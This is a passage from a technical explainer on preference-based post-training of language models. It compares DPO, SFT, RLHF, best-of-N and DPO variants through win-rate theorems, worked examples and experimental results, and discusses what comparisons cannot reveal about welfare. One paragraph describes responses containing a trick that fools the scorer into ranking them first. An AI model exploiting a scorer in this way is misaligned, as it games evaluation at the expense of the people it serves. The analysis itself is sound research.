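More varied data would reduce the problem, but DPO needs a lot of variety. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum, not during training. They also review a proof that methods using a fixed dataset need it to cover the responses of every model that training could produce. Reinforcement learning on the model's own output needs data covering only the best model's responses.

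### Why fresh comparisons are not enough

A developer could instead keep collecting comparisons during training, drawing one response from the current model and one from the starting model. This solves the coverage problem, but a model with a lower DPO loss can still have a lower win rate. Zhang and Ranganath show this with the three-response example at β = 1. The table compares their two models with RLHF's target, using the judge's exact preference probabilities.

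| Model | a | b | c | DPO loss | Win rate | Divergence | RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Model 2 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| RLHF's target | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.92 |

Moving from Model 2 to Model 1 improves the DPO loss. But it lowers the win rate and moves further from the starting model, so DPO fails even the weaker, regularised form of win-rate correspondence. The logit-win rate, which is the version RLHF maximises, also falls, from 1.17 to 1.13, so the correspondence fails for that version too.

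The mismatch comes from the probabilities the two models imply. The judge prefers b to c with probability 0.6. Model 1 implies 0.145, because it has cut b's share much more than c's. Model 2 implies 0.972, because it has almost stopped giving c. Model 1's figure is further from 0.6, but Model 2 has a higher loss on this pair because the loss penalises near-certainty heavily. Yet giving b instead of c is an improvement by the judge's preferences. The loss measures how well a model predicts verdicts, and a model can predict them badly while giving good responses.

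The implied probabilities match the judge's only at the target, and with fresh data even the target may not have the lowest loss. A model that gives a, b and c with probabilities 0.60, 0.27 and 0.13 has a loss of 0.46, compared with 0.48 for the target. Its predictions are slightly worse, but it produces fewer comparisons with nearly even odds. Zhang and Ranganath note that two published versions of DPO with fresh data leave this effect out of the model update by treating each new batch as fixed. Under that rule, the effect no longer pushes the model past the target.

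The same objections apply to several methods related to DPO. Identity preference optimisation, which Azar and colleagues proposed, replaces the logistic loss with a squared error that penalises deviation from a fixed gap between winner and loser. In the example with y₁, y₂ and y₃, this would stop the loser's probability from falling to zero, but it would still leave y₃'s probability undetermined, because y₃ appears in no record.

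### The target of supervised fine-tuning

SFT on preferred responses imitates the winners, so its target distribution is the distribution of winners in the data. Suppose both responses in each comparison come from the starting model, and let W(y) be y's win rate against that model. Response y can appear in either position, so the chance that it is the recorded winner is

S(y) = 2 × R(y) × W(y)

The formula matches the 1,000 comparisons described earlier. Response a wins 90 times against b, 74 or 75 times against c, and 10 times against itself, a total of about 174. The formula gives the same share, 2 × 0.1 × 0.872 = 0.174. The full target is 0.174 for a, 0.500 for b and 0.326 for c.

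Zhang and Ranganath's Theorem 5.1 gives the target's win rate against the starting model. The proof takes three steps:

1. The win rate is the sum of S(y) × W(y) over all responses, which is twice the sum of R(y) × W(y)². In other words, it is twice the average of W² over the starting model's responses.
2. The average of a square is the variance plus the square of the average. The average of W is 0.5, since this is the starting model's win rate against itself.
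3. The win rate is therefore 2 × (variance of W + 0.25), or

win rate = 0.5 + 2 × variance of W

In the example, the variance is 0.0173, so the win rate is 0.535. A model that always gives response a would have a win rate of 0.872. With several prompts, we calculate the variance for each prompt and then average.

The formula for S(y) helps explain why the gain is so small. W(y) can't exceed 1, so SFT can at most double a response's probability. RLHF has no such limit, and at β = 1 its target multiplies a's probability by 5.4.

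Zhang and Ranganath prove that the SFT target's win rate stays below 1 if the starting model has at least three possible responses. A short argument shows that it can't exceed two-thirds, whatever the judge's preferences. The win rate is twice the average of W², and that average is the chance that one response from the starting model beats two others in separate comparisons. If we draw three responses and have the judge compare every pair, at most one can beat both of the others. All three are equally likely to do so, so the chance for any one of them is at most a third.

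SFT fails win-rate consistency because its best solution doesn't have the highest win rate. It also fails win-rate correspondence. The SFT loss is the average of −log M(w), which is 1.02 for the target. A model that gives a, b and c with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has a much higher loss, 1.94, but a win rate of 0.789. Continuing SFT on the same winners would lower this model's win rate towards 0.535.

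A developer can raise the win rate further by repeating the process with new comparisons from the latest trained model. In the example, a second round of SFT would raise the win rate against the original starting model to 0.586, and a third to 0.658. Each round requires new judgments because training on the old winners again would have the same target as before.

### Stricter filters

Keeping the winner of each comparison is only one way to select training examples. Let f(y) be the chance that the developer keeps response y, averaged over its possible opponents and verdicts. The target is then R(y) × f(y), rescaled to add up to one. Zhang and Ranganath's Theorem 5.2 gives its win rate:

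win rate = 0.5 + (covariance of f and W) / (average of f)

The covariance measures how strongly the filter favours responses with high win rates. The average of f is the share of responses the developer keeps. The proof is similar to the previous one. The target's win rate is the average of f × W divided by the average of f, and the average of a product is the covariance plus the product of the averages. If the developer keeps winners, f equals W and the average of f is 0.5, which gives Theorem 5.1 again.

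Here are four filters applied to the starting model in the example:

| Responses kept | Share kept | a | b | c | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| Those that win one comparison | 0.50 | 0.174 | 0.500 | 0.326 | 0.535 |
| Those that win two separate comparisons | 0.27 | 0.285 | 0.468 | 0.248 | 0.583 |
| Those with a win rate above 0.8 | 0.10 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.872 |

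The last filter reaches the maximum, but the developer has to estimate each response's win rate and then discard nine responses in ten. A stricter filter raises the win rate only if it selects responses the judge prefers. A filter that kept one response in a hundred for reasons unrelated to the judge's preferences would leave the win rate at 0.5.

### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N sampling returns the highest-scoring of N responses and needs no training. A developer can also fine-tune a model on the selected responses, as Llama 2's developers did. SFT on preferred responses is close to best-of-2, with the judge's verdict in place of the score. SFT has a lower win rate (0.535) than best-of-2 with a reliable scorer (0.556) because the judge sometimes prefers the worse response.

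Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact distribution of the selected response. If no two responses have the same score, the probability of selecting y is

F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

where F(y) is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The first term is the chance that none of the N draws scores above y, and the second is the chance that all of them score below it. For b in the example, F is 0.9 and F⁻ is 0.4, so best-of-4 returns b with probability 0.9⁴ − 0.4⁴ = 0.630.

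| N | a | b | c | Divergence | log N − (N − 1)/N | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.650 | 0.160 | 0.146 | 0.193 | 0.556 |
| 4 | 0.344 | 0.630 | 0.026 | 0.501 | 0.636 | 0.626 |
| 16 | 0.815 | 0.185 | 0.000 | 1.525 | 1.835 | 0.803 |
| 64 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 2.292 | 3.175 | 0.872 |

Researchers had often used the formula in the sixth column as the exact divergence from the starting model. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. The bound is close when every response is so rare that the N draws are unlikely to include duplicates, which is typical of long texts. In the example, the true divergence can't exceed 2.303, the value for always giving response a, but the formula's value keeps growing with N.

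They also prove that the win rate can't exceed N/(N + 1) when the judge always prefers the higher-scoring response. If we draw N + 1 responses, N to select from and one as the opponent, each is equally likely to be the best, so the opponent is the best with probability 1/(N + 1). Duplicate responses produce ties, which lower the selected response's win rate.

In Beirami and colleagues' examples, where the judge never prefers the lower-scoring response, best-of-N achieves nearly the highest win rate possible at a given divergence. The gap can be larger when the judge sometimes does prefer it. If the judge in the three-response example always preferred a to b and b to c, best-of-4 would have a win rate of 0.742, and no model with the same divergence could exceed 0.747. With the judge's actual preferences, best-of-4 reaches 0.626 and the limit is 0.666. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores,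 so it shifts a lot of probability from c to b, although the judge prefers b to c only 60% of the time. An objective based on the plain win rate would put more of that probability on a.

A developer can also keep drawing until a response's score reaches a threshold. Beirami and colleagues show that if a share w of the starting model's responses reaches the threshold, the divergence is log(1/w) and, with the same kind of judge, the win rate is 1 − w/2. If one response in ten reaches the threshold, this method takes ten draws on average and gives a win rate of 0.95 with a divergence of 2.30. When duplicates are rare, best-of-N needs 19 draws to reach the same win rate, but it stays closer to the starting model, with a divergence of about 2.00.

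All of this assumes the scorer ranks responses correctly. Suppose 1% of the starting model's responses contain a trick that makes the scorer rank them first, but the judge ranks them last. Suppose also that the scorer and the judge agree on all other responses. The scorer is then wrong about only 2% of random pairs. The win rate rises to about 0.82 at N = 10, but falls to 0.37 at N = 100, because a hundred draws usually include at least one response with the trick.

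Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is nevertheless statistically optimal for win rate. They measure the scorer's error by how often it misjudges pairs of the starting model's responses. An earlier analysis had found best-of-N suboptimal, but it measured performance by average true reward and the scorer's error by squared differences in reward. Sriraman and Block object that doubling every score changes the squared error without changing which response best-of-N selects. They also question whether a true numerical reward exists when people only make comparisons. For developers who can't tune N carefully, they propose a variant that penalises responses the starting model is unlikely to give, and they prove that its performance doesn't deteriorate as N grows.

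### Choosing checkpoints and collecting responses

Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing DPO checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training, by win rate instead of loss. The developer should measure win rate on prompts held back from training, against the same anchor for every checkpoint. Zhang and Ranganath suggest that the mismatch between loss and win rate may also explain why it can help to stop DPO after one pass through the data, well before the loss shows overfitting.

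Measuring win rates requires new judgments, and detecting small differences requires many of them. The win rates of Model 1 and Model 2 differ by about 1.5 percentage points, so a developer would need around 7,500 independent comparisons for each model before the expected gap was twice its standard error. A few hundred would be enough to detect a collapse in a checkpoint's win rate.

For SFT, Zhang and Ranganath recommend collecting responses that vary more in how much the judge likes them, because the gain depends on the variance of W. Different wordings of equally good answers add nothing. Sampling more responses per prompt and keeping fewer of them also helps, as the table of filters shows.

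However, the improvement in Theorem 5.1 is relative to the source of the responses, so a developer who changes the source also changes the anchor. Suppose half of the collected responses come from the starting model and half are a useless response that always loses to the others. The variance of W is now much higher, and the SFT target has a win rate of 0.629 against the mixed source. But a model trained to match this target would give the useless response a quarter of the time, and its win rate against the starting model would be only 0.384. If the other half instead came from a stronger model that always gives response a, the win rate would be lower against the mixed source, at 0.586, but higher against the starting model, at 0.772.

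## Does maximising win rate directly work better in practice?

Maximising win rate directly does not reliably work better in practice. Zhang and Ranganath's two properties imply that RLHF should do better than DPO, and DPO better than SFT. In their own experiment, however, RLHF fell well short of the win rate expected of its target distribution, while SFT reached its predicted win rate. They attribute RLHF's shortfall to the difficulty of training rather than to the objective. Later work with larger models gives some support to that explanation, but the ranking of the methods changes with the model, the data and the tuning.

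### An experiment with a known judge

Testing the theory requires the true preference probabilities, which human labels don't provide. Zhang and Ranganath therefore trained a language model, Pythia-2.8b, to pick the better of two responses, and treated its probabilities as the true ones. They averaged its outputs over both orders of presentation. They also made the probabilities more extreme by multiplying every logit by five, which turns a probability of 0.6 into 0.88.

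The experiments used two datasets, OpenAssistant and HH, with a judge like this trained for each. In OpenAssistant, people had ranked several responses to each prompt. HH contains comparisons that Anthropic collected for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each judge relabelled the comparisons in its dataset and later scored the trained models on 100 held-out prompts. The training labels and the scores therefore came from the same preferences, which would not be true if the models had been trained on people's labels and evaluated with GPT-4.

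The starting model was another copy of Pythia-2.8b, fine-tuned on winners and losers alike. From there, they trained models with SFT, with DPO, and with KL-penalised h-win rates. For the h-win rates they varied three things:

- the function h, which was the identity, the logarithm or the logit;
- the penalty weight β, which was 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1;
- the source of the preference probabilities, which was the judge itself, a Bradley–Terry reward model, or a second judge model that doesn't assume Bradley–Terry.

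The two learned sources agreed with the true judge on 80% to 85% of pairs. There were 36 combinations for each dataset. RLHF is the one that combines the logit with a Bradley–Terry reward model. All 36 used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model.

### Predicted and actual win rates

On OpenAssistant, Zhang and Ranganath compared the win rate each method achieved after training with the win rate of its target distribution. SFT and DPO with a strong penalty matched their targets' win rates. DPO with a weak penalty fell short, and RLHF fell short by a wide margin.

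The table gives win rates over the starting model, in percent, for RLHF and three related objectives. "Opponent kept" is RLHF with the anchor's score still subtracted from the response's score.

| Dataset | Objective | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | RLHF | 70.5 | 63.9 | 69.4 | 54.6 |
| HH | RLHF, opponent kept | 51.8 | 54.6 | 68.7 | 56.9 |
| HH | Logit-win rate, true judge | 42.0 | 55.1 | 50.3 | 48.6 |
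| HH | Plain win rate, true judge | 65.3 | 66.4 | 68.4 | 45.1 |
| OpenAssistant | RLHF | 62.1 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 58.5 |
| OpenAssistant | RLHF, opponent kept | 60.7 | 61.8 | 73.1 | 60.4 |
| OpenAssistant | Logit-win rate, true judge | 49.6 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 46.2 |
| OpenAssistant | Plain win rate, true judge | 52.1 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 52.3 |

Win rates don't rise steadily from right to left in any row, although in theory they should, because a smaller β lets the target move further towards the best responses.

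Using the true judge didn't help either. Averaged over every h and β, it gave a win rate of 51.7% on HH, compared with 55.9% for the reward model and 57.8% for the second judge model. On OpenAssistant the figures were 55.6%, 59.3% and 58.2%. Errors in the learned preferences therefore can't explain why RLHF did so much worse than predicted.

No choice of h was consistently best. Across the 24 combinations of dataset, β and preference source, the plain win rate performed best in 10, the logit in 9 and the logarithm in 5. Of the 72 trained models, 19 had a win rate below 50%, so training had apparently made them worse.

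### Is optimization the problem?

On HH with β = 1, Zhang and Ranganath trained a model to maximise its plain win rate according to the true judge, and it reached 45.1%. The untrained model scores better on this objective, with a win rate of 50% and no penalty. This cell of the table is especially good evidence that the target isn't at fault, although the win rate was measured on held-out prompts rather than the training prompts.

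The two versions of RLHF provide another test. One subtracts the anchor's average score, which doesn't change which model is best. But Zhang and Ranganath estimated that average from a single sampled response, which adds noise to every training update. On HH with β = 0.001, dropping the subtraction raised the win rate from 51.8% to 70.5%. On OpenAssistant with β = 0.1, the noisier version did better, at 73.1% against 66.7%. Such large differences between objectives with the same best model suggest that the training procedure matters a great deal, but not that less noise always helps.

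Zhang and Ranganath also tested which features of a training run predicted its win rate. Lower training loss went with higher win rate (p = 8.27 × 10⁻⁵), but β (p = 0.133) and the source of the preferences (p = 0.968) were not significantly related to it. No two choices of h differed significantly. If the test on training loss used all 72 models, its p-value corresponds to a moderate rank correlation of about 0.45, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

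These tests could easily miss effects of the objective. The test for β is designed to detect a steady rise or fall, but the average win rate was highest at a middle value, with 59.8% for β = 0.1, compared with 53.1% for β = 1 and about 56% for the two smaller values. Pooling the datasets also hides differences between the functions. On HH, the plain win rate averaged 62.2%, the logit 57.0% and the logarithm 46.2%. On OpenAssistant, the logarithm did best, with 59.7%.

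Losses are hard to compare across choices of h, because each h has its own scale. The logarithm of a probability is lower than the probability, so the same model gets a worse value on the log objective than on the plain one. Since the log objective also produced the worst models on HH, part of the relationship between loss and win rate might come from the choice of h. Comparing runs that share the same h and β would avoid this problem.

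Zhang and Ranganath conclude that RLHF has the most theoretical merit, followed by DPO and then SFT, but that SFT is the easiest in practice and RLHF the hardest. They recommend running win-rate methods with several random seeds, combining methods, and looking for better ways to optimise win rate, such as techniques that reduce the noise in each update.

The experiment shows that PPO, with mostly default settings, often failed to optimise these objectives on one small model, but not that the objectives are inherently hard to optimise. The researchers tuned PPO's learning rate only on OpenAssistant, where many win rates have reported errors of three or four percentage points. They also picked PPO checkpoints by training loss, whereas *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) chose both PPO and DPO checkpoints by win rate on held-out prompts. Doing the same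 here might have improved the RLHF results.

### Do larger models give the same order?

Later studies use larger models, but they mostly compare final scores and don't check whether each method reaches its predicted win rate. Their rankings of the methods differ.

Raheja and Pochhi review two comparisons from 2024. One found that PPO beats DPO with careful tuning. The other, by Ivison and colleagues, found that using PPO instead of DPO improved results by 2.5%, while using better preference data improved them by 8%. So RLHF can outperform DPO, as the theory predicts, but the choice of data may matter more than the method.

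*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares methods under identical conditions at several model sizes and reports that their ranking changes between 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO) beat DPO by 8.9 percentage points. GRPO is a simpler variant of PPO that scores several responses to the same prompt and rewards those above the group's average.

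Which method does best can also depend on the amount of training data. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports accuracy on mathematics problems, where a checker can replace the judge. With 500 training examples, DPO reached 74%, GRPO 70% and SFT 61%. With 7,500, DPO rose to 78% and SFT to 72%, but GRPO fell to 48%. The paper's explanation is that GRPO learns nothing from a problem when its sampled answers are all right or all wrong, which happened more often as training went on. That is a failure of optimization, since correct answers would still have scored higher.

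*StatLLaMA* (2026), which adapted a language model to statistics, reports similar trouble. It switched from GRPO to DPO because GRPO was so sensitive to its settings and data.

### Fresh comparisons

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* why collecting new comparisons from the current model during training should help DPO. As the model improves, it writes more responses like those of its target, so each new batch of comparisons is more informative about such responses. Under Bradley–Terry and a simplified class of models, they prove that halving the error takes about four times as many comparisons with fixed data, but only a constant number of extra rounds with fresh data, provided each batch is large enough.

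One experiment compared fresh and fixed preference data by training Pythia-1.4B to summarise Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the labeller and GPT-5 mini as the judge. One version generated and labelled new pairs in each of five rounds. The other made five passes through the first round's pairs. Averaged over five runs, the win rate with fresh data kept improving and ended much higher, while the win rate with fixed data stopped improving early and fell after the first pass. But the fresh version also trained on about five times as many different comparisons, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of fresh responses from the benefit of more data.

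Freshness helps less if only the losing responses are new. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove that when the winners come from a fixed source and the losers from the current model, DPO with a small β is nearly the same as SFT on the winners with a KL penalty. This is because lowering the probability of the model's own random samples has no effect on average. More probable responses are sampled and lowered more often, but lowering one response raises the others, and the two effects cancel.

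They confirmed this on an 8-billion-parameter model using AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the model's answers to 805 instructions against GPT-4 Turbo's. The win rates here are adjusted for judges' tendency to favour longer answers. Before preference training, the model's win rate was 12.7%. SFT on the best responses in one dataset raised it to 35.8%, and DPO with fresh losers raised it to 37.6%. On a smaller dataset, SFT reached 18.7% and DPO reached 19.0%.

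The quality of the winning responses mattered more than the quality of the losing ones. With the worst available response as the loser, replacing low-quality winners with the best ones raised the adjusted win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. With the best response as the winner, changing the loser shifted the rate by at most three points. Making 10% of the data fresh added about five points with good winners but only two with poor ones, and increasing the share to 20% added nothing more.

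### Changing the DPO loss

Developers can also try to bring DPO's loss closer to win rate. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) focus on pairs where the reference model gives the loser a higher probability than the winner. Suppose the reference model makes the winner about one-twentieth (e⁻³) as probable as the loser, and training raises this ratio to 0.37 (e⁻¹). The trained model still favours the loser, but DPO with β = 1 gives the pair a weight of only 0.12 because the model has already improved so much relative to the reference.

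Their method, HyPO, treats the reference model as neutral on such pairs, which raises the weight to 0.73. On all other pairs it is identical to DPO. With the same starting model and settings, HyPO's responses beat DPO's 55.9% of the time. With some further changes, HyPO's unadjusted AlpacaEval win rate was 46.2% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 41.3% for DPO. On a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, it was 54.9%, compared with 49.2% for DPO. Tests on the Llama models suggest that roughly half of the gain came from the change in the loss, and the rest from a better reference model and a required margin between winner and loser.

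HyPO achieves this by giving up the match with RLHF's target. In the three-response example, the starting model gives a one-fifth as often as b, and the judge prefers a nine times in ten. With β = 1, RLHF's target makes a 1.8 times as probable as b, while minimising HyPO's loss on the comparisons of a with b alone makes it 8.2 times as probable. HyPO therefore allows a larger move away from the reference model. Yuan and colleagues tried only two values of β for DPO, so some of HyPO's advantage might disappear if DPO could move equally far.

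Many other variants don't improve on DPO. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that two well-known ones, CPO and KTO, often failed to beat it on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) compares several variants and finds that their ranking depends on the starting model.

Results for SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, conflict. Yuan and colleagues found that it beat DPO in all four of their main settings, and Raheja and Pochhi recommend it as the default for most developers. But DPO consistently beat SimPO in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, by Najafi and Fyshe (2025). Their experiments used smaller models, and updated only a small set of added parameters in the largest one, which could explain the difference.

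### Win rate and other abilities

A higher win rate can come with losses elsewhere. Najafi and Fyshe trained models of four sizes and measured both their win rate over the starting model on AlpacaEval's questions and their average accuracy on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. For DPO, the checkpoint with the highest win rate was never the one with the highest accuracy:

| Model size (parameters) | Highest win rate | Accuracy at that point | Highest accuracy | Win rate at that point |
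|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 16.3% | 32.8% | 33.1% | 6.2% |
| 360 million | 71.8% | 35.0% | 36.6% | 57.1% |
| 1 billion | 51.5% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 46.6% |
| 8 billion | 64.5% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 64.0% |

DPO was also unstable. At 1 billion parameters with β = 0.01, its win rate fell from about 45% to 12% over five passes through the data. Najafi and Fyshe had originally chosen β by reward accuracy, which led them to 0.01 for every model size.

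Accuracy doesn't always fall. Yuan and colleagues report that HyPO matched or beat their baselines on six similar tests. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, training on the best data improved mathematics and truthfulness scores as well as win rate.

It also doesn't contradict the case for win rate, which always depends on a chosen set of prompts. AlpacaEval consists of general instructions, so its win rate may not fall when a model gets worse at exam questions. A developer who cares about both could add exam questions to the prompts or measure accuracy separately. In the 8-billion-parameter case, choosing the more accurate checkpoint would have raised accuracy by 1.8 points and lowered win rate by half a point, and that difference in win rate is too small to detect reliably with AlpacaEval's 805 questions.

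## What can comparisons not reveal about what people value?

Comparisons can identify the best response to a prompt without revealing how much better it is than the others. Suppose one person judges 100 responses to a prompt and always picks the one they value more. A developer can find the best response in 99 comparisons by comparing each winner with the next response. If the person occasionally makes mistakes, this takes longer, but the developer can still repeat each comparison to see which response the person picks more often.

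The sizes of the gaps matter when the developer has to give up one thing to gain another. Suppose the person prefers a to b and b to c, and the developer can either always give b or toss a coin between a and c. If the person values the three responses at 1, 0.9 and 0, always giving b is better, because b is worth 0.9 and the coin toss is worth 0.5 on average. If the values are 1, 0.1 and 0, the coin toss is better. The person's choices between responses would be the same in both cases.

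Ordinal feedback shows only which response is better, while cardinal feedback also shows by how much. Welfare is how good the responses are for people, averaged over people and prompts. Most changes to a model make responses better for some people or prompts and worse for others, so whether a change raises welfare depends on how large the gains and losses are.

### Two populations with the same votes

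Suppose each person compares responses y and z once, and picks y with a probability that is the logistic function of how much more they value y than z. In one population, everyone values y more by 0.405. In another, 62.9% of people value y more by 3, and the other 37.1% value z more by 6. People pick y about 60% of the time in both populations, so we can't tell the two apart from these comparisons.

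| Group | Share of its population | Gap in favour of y | Chance of choosing y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform population | 100% | 0.405 | 0.600 |
| Divided population, majority | 62.9% | 3 | 0.953 |
| Divided population, minority | 37.1% | −6 | 0.002 |

In the divided population, P(y beats z) is 0.629 × 0.953 + 0.371 × 0.002 = 0.60, the same as in the uniform one. But the average gap in the divided population is 0.629 × 3 − 0.371 × 6 = −0.34, so z gives higher welfare there, while y does in the uniform population.

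Adding more voters would not help distinguish the two populations. Every h-win rate is also the same in both, so a developer who maximises win rate would give y to both. A reward model fitted to the divided population's votes would put y ahead by 0.405, although nobody in that population has a gap close to that size.

This happens because the logistic curve flattens at its ends. If the minority valued z over y by 3 instead of 6, they would choose y 4.7% of the time instead of 0.2%, and P(y beats z) would rise only from 0.600 to 0.617. The average gap, however, would change from −0.34 to +0.77, reversing the welfare ranking.

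Halpern and colleagues state the general result that win probabilities can't reliably identify which of two responses has the higher welfare unless the probability of choosing y is a linear function of the gap. If it were linear, averaging people's probabilities would amount to averaging their gaps. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) explain that sampling more people gives a better estimate of the average win probability, but welfare depends on the average gap, which can favour the response chosen less often.

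The result concerns data in which each person contributes one comparison. Several comparisons from the same person would reveal more, but real data are often close to the one-comparison case. Aiyer and Shao note that LMArena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average.

The ranking reverses only if strength of feeling is asymmetric. If people's gaps are spread symmetrically around the average, each person who favours y by more than the average is matched by someone who favours it by the same amount less, so the response with more votes also has the higher welfare. Aiyer and Shao cite *The Sign Estimator* (2025) for a method that recovers average values by assuming that people differ symmetrically.

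### Trade-offs between prompts

Comparisons can also be insufficient when only one person's preferences matter. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, consider a developer who has preferences over whole models and therefore cares more about some prompts than others. In their example, Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B has better spelling and style on two other prompts, worth 0.2 each. Model B wins on two of the three prompts, but Model A is far better overall.

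Their Theorem 4.1 says that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can always select the developer's favourite among the feasible models, whatever the developer's preferences and whichever models are feasible. The proof needs just two models and two prompts:

1. Model 1 gives the better response to one prompt, and Model 2 gives the better response to the other.
2. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt, but they disagree about which prompt matters more. One prefers Model 1 and the other prefers Model 2.
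3. Both developers would label every comparison the same way, so the algorithm receives the same data from each and must select the same model for both. It is wrong for one of them.

The proof depends on a restricted set of feasible models. Whitfill and Slocum count a model as feasible if the network can represent it and it is close enough to the pretrained model. If every model were feasible, one that gives the best response to every prompt would suit both developers, and comparisons would be enough to find it.

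A KL penalty can therefore force a trade-off between prompts even in a perfectly flexible model. Suppose the reference model gives a good and a bad response equally often to each of two equally common prompts, and the developer allows an average divergence of 0.347. The developer could use it all on one prompt, so that the model always gives the good response there and stays at 50% on the other, or spread it evenly, so that the model gives the good response 89% of the time on both. If a good response is worth 1 on each prompt, spreading is better, with a total of 1.78 against 1.50. If it is worth 100 on a medical prompt and 0.2 on the other, concentrating on the medical prompt is better, with a total of 100.1 against 89.2.

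Theorem 4.1 assumes verdicts without noise. If the developer's choices followed the Bradley–Terry model on every prompt, with the same known scale, their frequencies would reveal the size of each improvement and the theorem wouldn't apply. Whitfill and Slocum object that frequencies don't measure importance. Fixing an obvious spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice might each produce a response that beats the original nearly 100% of the time.

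They also looked for such trade-offs in a real DPO run. The overall loss fell, but 27 of 100 validation examples had a higher loss at the end than at the start. This is weak evidence about quality, since a model can have a worse DPO loss and still give better responses.

In another experiment, they measured how often ordinal data lead to the wrong model. Labellers chose between two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough to judge each model as a whole. DPO, using the labellers' choices on the separate prompts, favoured the model they preferred in 83% of 401 cases. Training on how much the labellers said they would pay for each improvement raised this to 90%.

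An 83% success rate is possible without information about the sizes of the improvements. If the three differences had random directions and exponentially distributed sizes, the model that won on more prompts would also have the larger total value 81% of the time.

### Prompts that a model treats alike

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consider a different restriction. They treat a pretrained model as a collection of strategies, each of which can turn any query into a response, and they treat later training as changing only which strategy the model uses for each query. They base this on evidence that later training mostly strengthens existing abilities, such as the finding that reinforcement learning on a single example can work well. Because there are far more possible queries than internal states, the model has to treat many queries alike.

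Their Example 3.2 has three queries, three strategies and a model that can't tell the queries apart, so it must handle them all in the same way. Here is a version with numbers:

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value on query 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Value on query 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Value on query 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total value | 2 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Win rate against an even mix | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

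Strategy C has the highest total, though it is never the best on any query. Maximising win rate selects A instead. No other rule could reliably do better from the same data, because if C's values were 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, every comparison would come out the same, but C's total would be 1.3 and A would be the right choice. A model that recognised query 3 could use B there and A elsewhere, for a total of 3, and noiseless comparisons would be enough to discover this.

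By Theorem 3.3, for every pretrained model and training algorithm, there is some way of valuing responses for which the trained model is worse than the best reachable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, noiseless comparisons from a single consistent judge, and even if the strategies' values on each query must add up to one. The result requires many more queries than strategies or internal states.

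The square root comes from a construction in voting theory. Suppose a model has 100 strategies and can't distinguish ten equally common groups of queries, each with a different best strategy. Whatever the algorithm does, its model must use at least one of those ten strategies no more than 10% of the time. Suppose that strategy is worth 1 on the group where it is best and every other strategy is worth 0 there, while on the other nine groups every strategy is worth almost exactly 0.01. The comparisons can't reveal which group has the strong preference. Always using the neglected strategy would be worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, but the algorithm's model is worth at most 0.1 × 0.109 + 0.9 × 0.009 = 0.019, nearly six times less.

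The theorem also covers models that can distinguish between some queries. Zhao and colleagues prove that the queries can still be grouped so that every reachable model uses nearly the same mix of strategies on each group.

Noise in people's choices can reveal the strength of a preference, and Zhao and colleagues accept that it helps under the usual logistic formula. But their Theorem 3.4 considers a judge who prefers response i to response j with probability u(i)/(u(i) + u(j)), where u is the value. Doubling every value on a query leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the data can't be used to tell which queries matter most. The loss factor can then grow in proportion to the number of strategies, although this result drops the requirement that values add up to one.

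They suggest this is one reason RLHF has been poor at teaching models to reason. Backtracking, in which a model stops to check and revise its work, resembles strategy C because it wastes time on easy problems but can lead to the right answer on a hard one. For each of 50 questions, they took two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to choose. It preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. However, using only correct answers excludes the cases in which a model would have been wrong without backtracking. Ordinary preference data would include some of those cases, and the answer with backtracking would often be preferred in them.

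### How much welfare can a method lose?

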